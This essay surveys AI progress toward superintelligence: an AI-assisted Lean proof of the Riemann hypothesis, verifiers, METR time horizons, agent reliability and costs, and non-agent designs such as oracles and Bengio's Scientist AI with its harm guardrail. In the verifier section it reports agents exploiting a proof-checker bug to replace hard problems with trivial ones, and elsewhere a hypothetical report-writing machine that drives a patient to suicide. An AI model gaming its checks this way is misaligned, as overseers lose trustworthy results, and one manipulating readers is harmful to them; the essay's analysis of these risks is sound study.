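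On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If $\pi(x)$ is the number of primes up to $x$ and $\mathrm{Li}(x)$ is a standard smooth estimate of it, the hypothesis is equivalent to the two never differing by more than a constant times $\sqrt{x}\log x$. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the proof came as 17 million lines of Lean without a paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

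A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it. They had checked four things:

- The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people confirmed this.
- The code proves that exact statement and not something that merely looks like it. Two independent tools compared them.
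- The proof is valid and doesn't exploit a bug in Lean. Several separately written checkers accepted it.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, separately checked all 175,187 files and found no errors or hidden assumptions. On November 25, a team at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a 76,000-line version of the proof, which was about 220 times shorter.

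The proof is weaker evidence about what a model can do alone. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) relays a comparison between Alpöge's months of expert guidance and the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) summarizes Alpöge's account, in which Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

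Progress was faster than Anthropic had expected. In August, an internal version of Claude tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but it raised a lower bound in a closely related question from 41.6% to 67.2%. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic as saying it did not expect the techniques behind that result to lead to a proof. The proof came about three months later, though it may not have used those techniques.

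Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argues that AI's success with the Riemann hypothesis can't be dismissed as a case of a famous problem happening to suit AI, as earlier successes could be, because people had named the hypothesis in advance as the test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes his conclusion that the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test".

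### What a verifier contributes

A verifier is a procedure that reliably distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones, and the proof checker Lean is about as reliable as any. If a model solves a problem on a fraction $p$ of its attempts, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^k$. With $p=1\%$ and 500 attempts, the chance is 99.3%, and a verifier can identify the successful attempt. Without a verifier, the user has 500 answers, about five of them correct, and a random pick is correct 1% of the time. Taking the most common answer helps only if the correct answer is more common than each wrong one.

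Harder problems require a more accurate verifier. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer but also 1% of wrong ones. For the problem above, about half the accepted answers would be right. If the model solves a problem only once in 10,000 attempts, the same verifier would accept about a hundred wrong answers for every right one.

Checking a proof can also take far less time than finding one. The Riemann proof took months to find, but one independent checker checked all of it in 28 minutes, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). Developers can also use a verifier to set the rewards in reinforcement learning, but the model may learn to satisfy the verifier without solving the problem. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker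 that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others soon copied the trick.

The other achievements that Genewein and colleagues list include moving a 500,000-line program to another programming language in under two weeks and finding nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux. Like mathematics, these tasks have good tests, since someone can run the program or try the attack and see whether it works. Many tasks have such tests, but much of people's intellectual work is harder to check. A drug trial gives a reliable answer but takes years. A company can't rerun a decade to see how a different strategy would have done. The only way to judge a legal ruling or a history book may be to ask other people's opinions.

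A model gets much less reliable feedback on its explanations than on its proofs, because no program can certify that an explanation is clear. In August, Alpöge also announced, in a nearly 100-page paper written using Claude, that the six-dimensional sphere has what geometers call a complex structure. The geometer Mohammed Abouzaid complained to Quanta Magazine that the paper was poorly written. Rubinstein's human-readable account of the Riemann proof, a 265-page working draft, is also incomplete, because it still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright.

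In *Grounded Scaling*, Ding and Wang (2026) suggest that commerce could supply the missing verifiers, since it is clear whether a payment has cleared or a shipment has arrived. They calculate that if each step of a six-step purchase succeeds 90% of the time, the whole purchase succeeds only 53% of the time without retries. If the agent could check each step and repeat it once after a failure, the success rate would rise to 94%, which shows how much a verifier can help even in routine work. Ding and Wang both work at Alibaba, which runs online marketplaces. The signals they propose are narrow, since a delivery record can show that the goods arrived but not whether buying them was a good idea.

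### Failures on easy questions

A model that could help prove the Riemann hypothesis might still miscount the coffee mugs in a picture. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions like this, in 136 groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When a group counted as solved only if a model answered all four variants correctly four times each, the same five models solved an average of 85.8% of the groups.

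Requiring sixteen correct answers in a row is a strict standard. A model that made independent errors 1% of the time would score 85%. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% of single tries right, which would give it a score of only 70% if its errors were independent. It actually scored 92.4%, because it failed the same few questions nearly every time and was almost perfectly consistent on the rest. Most of its remaining errors are therefore blind spots rather than random slips, so asking again wouldn't help. Some blind spots are common to many models. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

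Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers to visual perception, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its consistency score from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on vision questions. This is a problem for the idea that search at test time can make up for a weak predictor, because a model that has misread the picture reasons from the wrong facts.

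The test doesn't show that the best models are worse than people at these questions. Unaided volunteers got 90.8% of the original questions right on a single try, a lower score than the top five models, and nobody tested whether the volunteers would answer consistently. The selection of questions also favoured people, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one of several slightly older models had got wrong and that at least three of four volunteers had solved.

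However, people and models make mistakes on very different kinds of questions. Before that filtering, people did best on vision and worst on mathematical and rule-following questions, the opposite of the models. A superintelligence has to be good at nearly everything, so this unevenness matters more than the averages. The unevenness may not last, since Claude Fable 5.1 scored 30.5% for consistency on vision and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 62.4%.

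### Whether intelligence is always specialized

François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC series of puzzle tests, holds that no intelligence is general. In the essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), Chollet argues that a mind works only in the setting that shaped it, and doubts that a human brain placed in an octopus's body would survive for more than a few days. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. By this standard, a high score after training on a million similar problems is little evidence of intelligence.

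Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, reached a similar view by comparing the number of possible visual tasks with the number of possible brains. About a million nerve fibres carry signals from the eye to the brain. If each is either on or off, there are $2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$ possible ways to sort the signals into two categories. LeCun estimated that all the brain's connections hold about $3.2\times10^{15}$ bits of information, enough to distinguish at most $2^{3.2\times10^{15}}$ brains. So people can learn only a tiny fraction of possible visual tasks, and they seem general to themselves because they rarely think of the others. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), which LeCun co-wrote, proposes dropping AGI as a goal in favour of systems that can quickly learn to exceed people at any important task.

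Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialize to some degree, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies. But he argued that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, so they could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data.

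Neither LeCun's argument nor Hassabis's settles much. Nearly all of the possible tasks in LeCun's argument have no pattern, and nobody would want them solved. Hassabis's condition of "enough time" is too loose, since Levin search can also find any solution that a program can produce and check, even if that takes longer than the age of the universe. LeCun himself described the dispute as largely about vocabulary. A superintelligence only has to outperform people at nearly all the intellectual tasks they care about, and a system that could learn to beat people at any of those tasks would come close to qualifying, whether or not it is called general.

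The practical argument for specialization is that a system wastes effort on abilities its task doesn't need. The mathematical results count against a strong version of this argument, because Claude is a general-purpose language model rather than a dedicated theorem prover. Chollet's point about efficiency is harder to answer, because a person who keeps miscounting objects can improve with practice, whereas a deployed model's parameters stay fixed until its developers train a new version.

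### The abstraction barrier

Models trained on human writing might also be limited to human concepts. Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of Genewein's, calls this the abstraction barrier. Lerchner argues that computation only manipulates symbols, and that new basic concepts can arise only after someone who experiences the world connects those symbols to it. If this is right, current models would be superhuman in speed and memory but could only recombine what people have already thought of.

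Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but where the text contains only scientific knowledge from before Isaac Newton. They think it is highly improbable that such a model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism to build on.

They are probably right, but no person reasoned from pre-Newtonian books to general relativity either. That took more than two centuries, as people invented the missing mathematics, built instruments and measured things that no earlier book contained. A fairer comparison would give the model telescopes, a laboratory and a way to keep what it learned. If it still failed, that would suggest a real barrier, while success would mean that the original obstacle was missing data. Hassabis has proposed a smaller test, whether an AI with the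 information Einstein had in the early 1900s could come up with general relativity, and said in 2025 that the answer was clearly no.

Lerchner's requirement of an experiencing agent is also stronger than necessary for the rest of the argument. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, reached superhuman strength in chess and Go by playing against itself, without imitating human games. Its designers gave it the rules, but it found strategies they hadn't given it. Genewein and colleagues would class this as exploring a known space of ideas, along with the automated proofs of new theorems. They reserve the highest kind of creativity for new ways of thinking, such as quantum theory.

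Even without Lerchner's claim about experience, a new scientific concept has to match reality, and the experiments to test it take time. Genewein and colleagues therefore suggest that progress past the barrier might go at the speed of laboratory work rather than computing. Mathematics has no such delay, so it's a good place to look for a machine-made concept. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, says the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years, which sounds like recombination on a very large scale. But the Lean and Mathlib communities speak of its "new ideas". Until people can read the whole argument, it will be hard to tell how new those ideas are, or how many of them came from Claude.

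## The autonomous agent

Testing an idea against reality means doing something and looking at what happens. An autonomous agent can do this, because it pursues a goal by choosing its own actions over many steps and reacting to the results. Each step is one turn of a loop:

- It observes its surroundings.
- It updates its memory with the new observation.
- It chooses an action that it expects to bring the goal closer.
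- It carries out the action, which affects what it observes next.

In symbols, the memory at step $t$ is $m_t=f(m_{t-1},a_{t-1},o_t)$ and the next action is $a_t=\pi(m_t,g)$, where $o$ is an observation, $a$ is an action and $g$ is the goal. The rule $\pi$ is called the policy. In an agent built on a language model, the memory is mostly a text record, and the model serves as the policy.

A thermostat meets most of this definition. It measures the temperature, switches the heating on or off and measures again. But it has almost no memory and only one rule, so if someone leaves a window open, it keeps the heating on. In 1890 the psychologist William James wrote that iron filings drawn to a magnet stop at a card placed in the way, while Romeo would climb a wall to reach Juliet. A thermostat is closer to the filings, because it can't try another way to warm the room, such as closing the window.

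During a game, a chess engine adapts to every reply and gets around obstacles very well, so it is an agent, but only on the board. If someone gives it a single position and asks for the best move, the same program is an oracle. A chatbot that answers and then waits is barely an agent, since the user decides what happens next. Surrounding software can turn the same model into an agent, so agency belongs to the whole system rather than the network inside it.

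A company easily qualifies as an autonomous agent. It tracks its sales, keeps records, revises its plans and can pursue an aim for longer than any employee's career. But its departments may work against each other, so its behaviour as a whole may not serve any one goal very well.

### Agents as maximizers of expected utility

Economists idealize an agent as a maximizer of expected utility. The agent gives each possible outcome $s$ a number $U(s)$ for how good it is, and takes the action

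$$a^*=\arg\max_a\sum_s P(s\mid a)\,U(s)$$

An agent that maximizes expected utility would choose an action with a 60% chance of an outcome worth 100, and otherwise nothing, over a guaranteed 50, because the action's expected utility is 60. AIXI is a special case in which the utility is total reward and the probabilities come from Solomonoff's mixture.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern laid the foundation for the idealization in the 1940s, when they proved that an agent whose preferences between gambles meet four conditions behaves as if it maximized the expected value of some utility function. The agent must be able to compare any two gambles, and its preferences must not form a cycle. A small enough change in the probabilities must never reverse a strict preference. If the agent prefers one gamble to another, it must still do so when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third.

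An agent that breaks these conditions can lose money. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 for each swap to something it prefers. A trader can lead it from A to C to B and back to A, leaving it with what it started with and $3 less. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that capable systems will tend to lose such weaknesses, either because their developers fix them or because a system that can modify itself has a reason to fix them. On this view, the more capable an agent becomes, the more it resembles an expected-utility maximizer.

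The AI researcher Rohin Shah pointed out in 2018 that this conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because any behaviour maximizes some utility function. A robot that only twitches, for example, perfectly maximizes a function that assigns 1 to every history in which it twitches exactly as it does and 0 to every other history. We can therefore predict nothing from the theorem until we restrict what the utility function may depend on. Even then, a translation program whose goals concern only the current sentence could be perfectly coherent without planning for the future.

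The condition that an agent can compare any two options is doubtful too. As the philosopher Elliott Thornley has argued, an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid being exploited if it never accepts an option worse than one it has already turned down.

Shah seems right about the logic. If capable agents do end up with long-range goals, it will be because people train them on long tasks, which they have plenty of commercial reasons to do. The ideal also doesn't show how to do the hard part of building an agent, which is working out the probabilities and finding a good action in a reasonable time.

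### Learning from experience

An agent can collect the data it lacks. Suppose a machine part fails above some unknown temperature, and the highest safe setting is one of 1,024. An agent that always tests the middle of the remaining range finds the limit in 10 tests. A system that only reads the results of tests that others ran in random order would need about 680 on average. An agent can also tell causes from coincidences by acting, which is often impossible from doctors' notes alone. For example, it could assign a drug at random and see whether the patients who got it recover more often.

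David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made the best-known case for this approach in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that models trained on human data are running out of good data and can't discover what people don't yet know. They want agents that learn from one continuous stream of experience over months or years, with rewards from the environment rather than from a person's opinion of an answer. A human rater who judges a plan before anyone tries it will mark down a good plan they don't understand, which limits the agent to ideas that people already appreciate.

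The main example in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for proving theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated about 100 million more by working with a proof checker. This is good evidence that experience can take a system well beyond its human examples, but it comes from a field where an attempt requires almost no resources and software can reliably check the result.

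Elsewhere the reward is harder to find. Silver and Sutton suggest measurements such as heart rate for a health agent or exam results for a tutor, with feedback from users to adjust which measurements count. A single measurement can be misleading, since an agent rewarded for lowering a user's resting heart rate could recommend beta blockers, which slow the heart without making the user fitter. Rewards for long tasks are also sparse. In pretraining, a model learns something from every word, whereas an agent that works for a day may get one number at the end. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the result of each attempt provides about 0.01 bits of information on average. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates that a model can absorb between a thousand and a million times less information in an hour of reinforcement learning than in an hour of pretraining, according to *The Scaling Series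 Discussion Thread*.

The approach also depends on agents continuing to learn after training. Today's agents mostly keep notes instead. Notes work for facts, such as which tool crashes on large files, but they store skills poorly. Updating the parameters during use is risky because training a network on new material tends to overwrite what it learned before. Developers can avoid this by collecting the records of many agents and training the next model on them, which is still learning from experience but with a delay of months.

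Finally, an agent on a long task has to notice its mistakes and recover from them, because it may base the next fifty steps on a mistake that would spoil only one answer from a chatbot.

### How METR measures task length

The most widely used evidence on long tasks comes from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley. Its researchers introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an agent can complete in 50% of attempts.

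METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a program that scores the result. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes 2 hours and another 8, it counts as a 4-hour task. Each agent then gets six attempts at every task, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. METR fits the curve

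$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha-\beta\log_2 t$$

where $p$ is the agent's chance of success on a task of length $t$. The 50% horizon is the length at which $p$ is one half, or $2^{\alpha/\beta}$.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can run. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems also don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand workers could each solve one. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem.

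On this measure, agents have improved very quickly. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes. OpenAI's o3 reached 110 minutes in 2025, and GPT-5 about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives figures of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the record would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026.

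By then METR's test was running out of hard tasks. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On November 20 it published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. The 2025 paper had found a doubling time of seven months since 2019, with signs of a speed-up from 2024.

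Forecasts depend heavily on which of those rates holds. Lengthening the horizon from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour working year takes 5.6 doublings, which is 20 months at the recent pace and more than three years at the older one. Even a year-long horizon wouldn't by itself amount to superintelligence, because the measure compares an agent with one professional. The measure is also undefined for tasks that no person can complete.

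### How much the horizon measures

The human completion times are the weakest part of the data. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that METR had no valid measured time for 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite it used before the November update, and used an expert's value instead. Measured times are even scarcer for long tasks. METR (2026) had them for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take at least 8 hours.

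These errors affect the level of the horizon much more than its growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the data in several ways, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. However, a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting the people who tried and failed raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, because averaging only the successful attempts underestimates how long hard tasks take. There is also a bias in the other direction, because METR's professionals are new to each project and someone who already knew it would need less time. An agent with an 8-hour horizon may therefore handle much less than a day of an experienced employee's work.

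Multiplying the horizon by a given factor is also harder at some lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally difficult for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The larger doubt is whether the results carry over to other work. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. Agents also do worse on messier tasks, and their success rate is substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test scores the work.

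The November update tested models' judgment directly. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. But METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

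Data from inside companies show a similar gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares projected METR horizons at an 80% success rate with the tasks that models complete inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that the projections are 33 and 41 times longer. Part of that gap may come from the projections, since Naam estimated the horizons from a general index of AI capability and METR didn't measure them. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) used no projections and also found a shortfall. None of the six models that Hong tested on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

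### The constant-failure-rate model

If an agent can do an eight-hour task, it might seem able to do a sixteen-hour task by doing two eight-hour tasks in a row. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offered a simple explanation of why it often can't. Suppose an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of human working time that a task represents. Its chance of success on a task of length $t$ is then

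$$S(t)=2^{-t/T}$$

where $T$ is the 50% horizon. The horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive atom, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

With a 16-hour horizon, the agent succeeds 71% of the time on an 8-hour task. Its chance of completing two such tasks in a row is 0.71 × 0.71, or 50%. On a 160-hour task, about a month of work, its chance is $2^{-10}$, or 0.1%. To succeed 99% of the time, it can only take on tasks of less than 14 minutes. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the permissible length by about ten. Recovering the lost length takes about 3.3 doublings of the horizon, or about two years if the horizon doubles every seven months and one year if it doubles every 3.6 months.

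The model fitted the early data fairly well. It predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. The model fitted human performance less well. People succeeded on about 50% of tasks that took an hour and a half and still on more than 20% of tasks that took twelve hours, where a constant failure rate would give 0.4%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data mix people of different ability.

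In February 2026 Ord abandoned the constant rate, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after another researcher fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve. That curve can be written as

$$S(t)=2^{-(t/T)^k}$$

With $k=1$ it is Ord's original model, and with $k$ below 1 the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Every AI model in the data had a $k$ below 1, typically about 0.6. For people it was about 0.37. For a 16-hour horizon, the three values give quite different results:

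| | Constant rate ($k=1$) | Typical AI agent ($k=0.6$) | People ($k=0.37$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on an 8-hour task | 71% | 63% | 59% |
| Success on a 160-hour task | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |
| Longest task with 99% success | 14 minutes | 50 seconds | under 1 second |

So the newer data suggest that agents have a better chance at very long tasks than Ord first thought, but are further from high reliability. The bottom row shouldn't be taken literally, since people clearly manage some tasks of more than a second with 99% reliability. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than this one, and Ord notes that it gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long. There are too few very short tasks to settle which curve is right.

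A falling failure rate might mean that agents find the right approach and stick to it. It might also come from mixing easy tasks with hard ones, a possibility Ord anticipated in the 2025 paper. If an agent fails quickly on the hard tasks, most of the tasks it has not yet failed will be easy, so the average failure rate falls even if the rate on each task is constant.

METR's results for GPT-5 favour the second explanation. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. With a 50% chance on every task, it would have succeeded on all six attempts at only 1 task in 64. Which explanation is right affects how useful an agent with a 6% success rate on month-long tasks would be. If the agent has a 6% chance on each task, a company with a good verifier could run a hundred attempts at the same task and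 almost certainly get a success. Extra attempts would not help if the agent can always do 6% of the tasks and never the others.

### What agents cost

METR generally runs agents until more spending stops helping, so its horizons measure what agents can do regardless of whether it is affordable. Ord examined affordability in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025). Over seven years, model size had grown about 4,000-fold and the amount of text a model produces per task about 100,000-fold. Efficiency gains had offset some of the resulting increase in cost, but it was unclear how much.

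Ord divided the cost of reaching a given horizon by the horizon's length to get an hourly rate to compare with the $120 an hour assumed for a software engineer in METR's data. The agents' lowest rates ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 to $40 for o3. Rates were much higher near the agents' limits. GPT-5 went from about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Since an agent fails half the time at its 50% horizon, a user who can recognize a failure and try again would pay about $700 for each successful hour of o3's work.

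Agents with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly rates. If that continued, the most capable agents would at first be too expensive for most uses, and practical applications would fall further behind METR's trend. But Ord's comparison covers only a few models, and its OpenAI prices were estimates based on an older, expensive model. Ord called the evidence moderate in the essay, but later described it in the discussion thread as "weak evidence of a noisy trend".

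The method probably also overstates the cost. Ord used the spending limit per task, which has to be high enough to cover the longest and most expensive successes, and divided it by a horizon shorter than those tasks. Comparing the actual cost of each successful run with the human cost of the same task gives much lower figures, which haven't clearly risen as horizons have grown.

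## Superintelligence without an autonomous agent

AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than any scientist, yet it pursues no goal and takes no actions. Some researchers think a superintelligence could work this way across nearly every subject. Many of them favor this design for safety, since a system with no aims of its own has nothing to gain by deceiving people or resisting shutdown. The main proposals differ in what people give the system and what it returns.

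| Design | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | A question | An answer |
| Comprehensive AI Services | A task with a budget and a deadline | The finished task, if necessary from a newly developed service |
| Scientist AI | A statement and its context | The probability that the statement is true, with supporting reasons |

### Oracles

An oracle can take on questions as big as how to build a cheaper solar cell. A person could run a long project with one by describing the situation, asking what to do next, doing it and reporting what happened. This is the same loop an agent runs, except that the person supplies the observations and carries out the actions. If the person has the skill to follow the advice, the pair can do most of what an agent built on the same model could do, only more slowly.

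A system limited to text can still pursue goals. A participant in the online debate *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"* imagines a machine that has to eliminate a patient's disease but can only write reports. It writes one so terrifying that the patient dies by suicide, which technically eliminates the disease. This machine chooses its words for their effect on the reader, whereas a real oracle would first work out the most accurate answer and decide separately how to present it.

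Even an honest oracle may recommend that an agent replace it. Suppose someone asks for the best plan that their resources allow. *Tools want to become agents* points out that those resources include the AI itself, so the best plan may be one that the AI carries out. The person can refuse, but must then accept a plan that the oracle rates as worse.

### Comprehensive AI Services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler objected to the habit of picturing superintelligence as a single mind with goals. He proposed a model called Comprehensive AI Services, based on how people make AI systems and what they use them for. A service does a particular task and then stops. *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research* (Lee, 2021) summarizes Drexler's definition of a service as bounded results from bounded resources in bounded time. For example,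 a service might translate a contract by noon for at most five dollars.

*The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler's slides for a January 2019 workshop, sets out the argument in a few lines. AI systems come from research and development, which consists of tasks, and AI can automate tasks. Once AI services do much of AI development, they produce better services, including ones that develop AI. The technology then improves recursively without any single system rewriting itself. Eventually the services cover every task that people can do, and more.

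The collection as a whole is general because it can develop a service for any task it doesn't yet cover. In the talk *Reframing superintelligence*, Drexler said that "comprehensive" in comprehensive AI services (CAIS) serves the same purpose as "general" in AGI. The collection could still include agents as products for customers who want them, but progress wouldn't depend on agents.

"Comprehensive" is a high standard. If services cover 95% of the steps in a typical project, a project with 20 independent steps has only a 36% chance of needing no human work. At 99.9% coverage, the chance is 98%.

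Someone also has to divide a large project into tasks and notice when the result of one step means the plan for another must change. People could do this, but they would limit how fast and how well the system works. A service that did it for months, revising the plan as results came in, would be hard to distinguish from an agent. Drexler's model allows such a service, since the service can have a budget and a deadline like any other. But if the hardest projects all need one, agents are more necessary than Drexler suggests.

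### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It pairs a model that generates theories to explain the world with a model that uses those theories to answer questions. Both keep track of uncertainty, so if several theories fit the data, the answer should reflect all of them. LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to build the design, describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and the ability to affect the world. The Scientist AI is meant to be as intelligent as possible, with little goal-directedness or ability to affect the world.

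*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea in detail, starting with the training data. An ordinary language model learns to continue human text, so it may also learn to imitate the writers' aims. The Scientist AI's training data would instead present most text as claims. For example, "This drug is safe" would become "the manufacturer wrote that this drug is safe", which leaves open whether the drug is safe. The manufacturer may have made the claim because the drug is safe or because the company wants to sell it.

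A part called the Predictor then estimates probabilities. For hard questions, a second part, the Explainer, suggests statements that would help. Suppose the question is whether a new compound damages the liver, and the Explainer suggests that the liver might turn the compound into a toxic product. If the Predictor gives that a 30% chance, and puts the risk of damage at 60% if it's true and 2% if it's false, the overall risk is

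$$0.3\times0.6+0.7\times0.02=0.194$$

or about 19%. The user gets the number along with the reasoning behind it.

The most unusual restriction is that training may never reward the Predictor for what its answers cause. This rules out much of the learning from experience that Silver and Sutton recommend, as well as rewards for pleasing users. However, developers may add later observations to the data for the next version. They can also include proofs and the results of computations as facts, so the system could still learn a lot from a proof checker.

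An answer can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the published forecast is below 20%, but a 95% chance if the forecast is higher, because depositors would rush to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 5% and 95% would both be accurate. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice between such forecasts to ordinary software outside the Predictor. This software follows explicit rules that people can inspect, and it could, for example, pick the less harmful forecast.

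This software also contains a guardrail, which withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by a set amount or more. With a limit of 1, it would block an answer that raised the chance of harm from 0.1% to 0.5%, which increases the log-odds by 1.6. However, twenty answers that each added 0.5 would all pass, though together they would multiply the odds of harm by about 22,000. Bengio and colleagues set a separate limit for the whole series of answers, but they assume that an honest Predictor would stay within it.

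They also prove that the probability of training a dangerous Predictor is at most $C\times R$. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training loss before training starts, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. They argue that both numbers should be small but don't measure them.

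None of this shows that the Predictor would be superhuman. Its accuracy is guaranteed only in the limit as data and computing power increase, and Bengio and colleagues don't say how much of each is enough. They specify what converting text into claims must achieve but don't give an algorithm for it. They also assume that a system trained mostly on claims will learn to judge what is true in areas where it has few direct observations. If that assumption is wrong, the Scientist AI might be worse than an ordinary chatbot at judging facts about everyday life.

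### What LawZero has built

LawZero began in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars. *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports that some of the money will go towards dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada.

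So far LawZero has produced mostly theory, with some experiments on existing models. In one set of experiments, its researchers disturbed the internal activity of language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and the models could often identify the sentence where the disturbance occurred. This result may help researchers learn whether a model can notice that it is in training, but the experiments didn't test the Predictor.

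LawZero plans to show its first working products in 2027. The first would be a guardrail that estimates whether another AI's next action is likely to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. A guardrail can be useful without being superintelligent, because checking an action is often easier than thinking of it. But to judge the plans of a superintelligent agent, a guardrail might have to understand the world about as well as the agent does.

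### Designing a drug with an oracle

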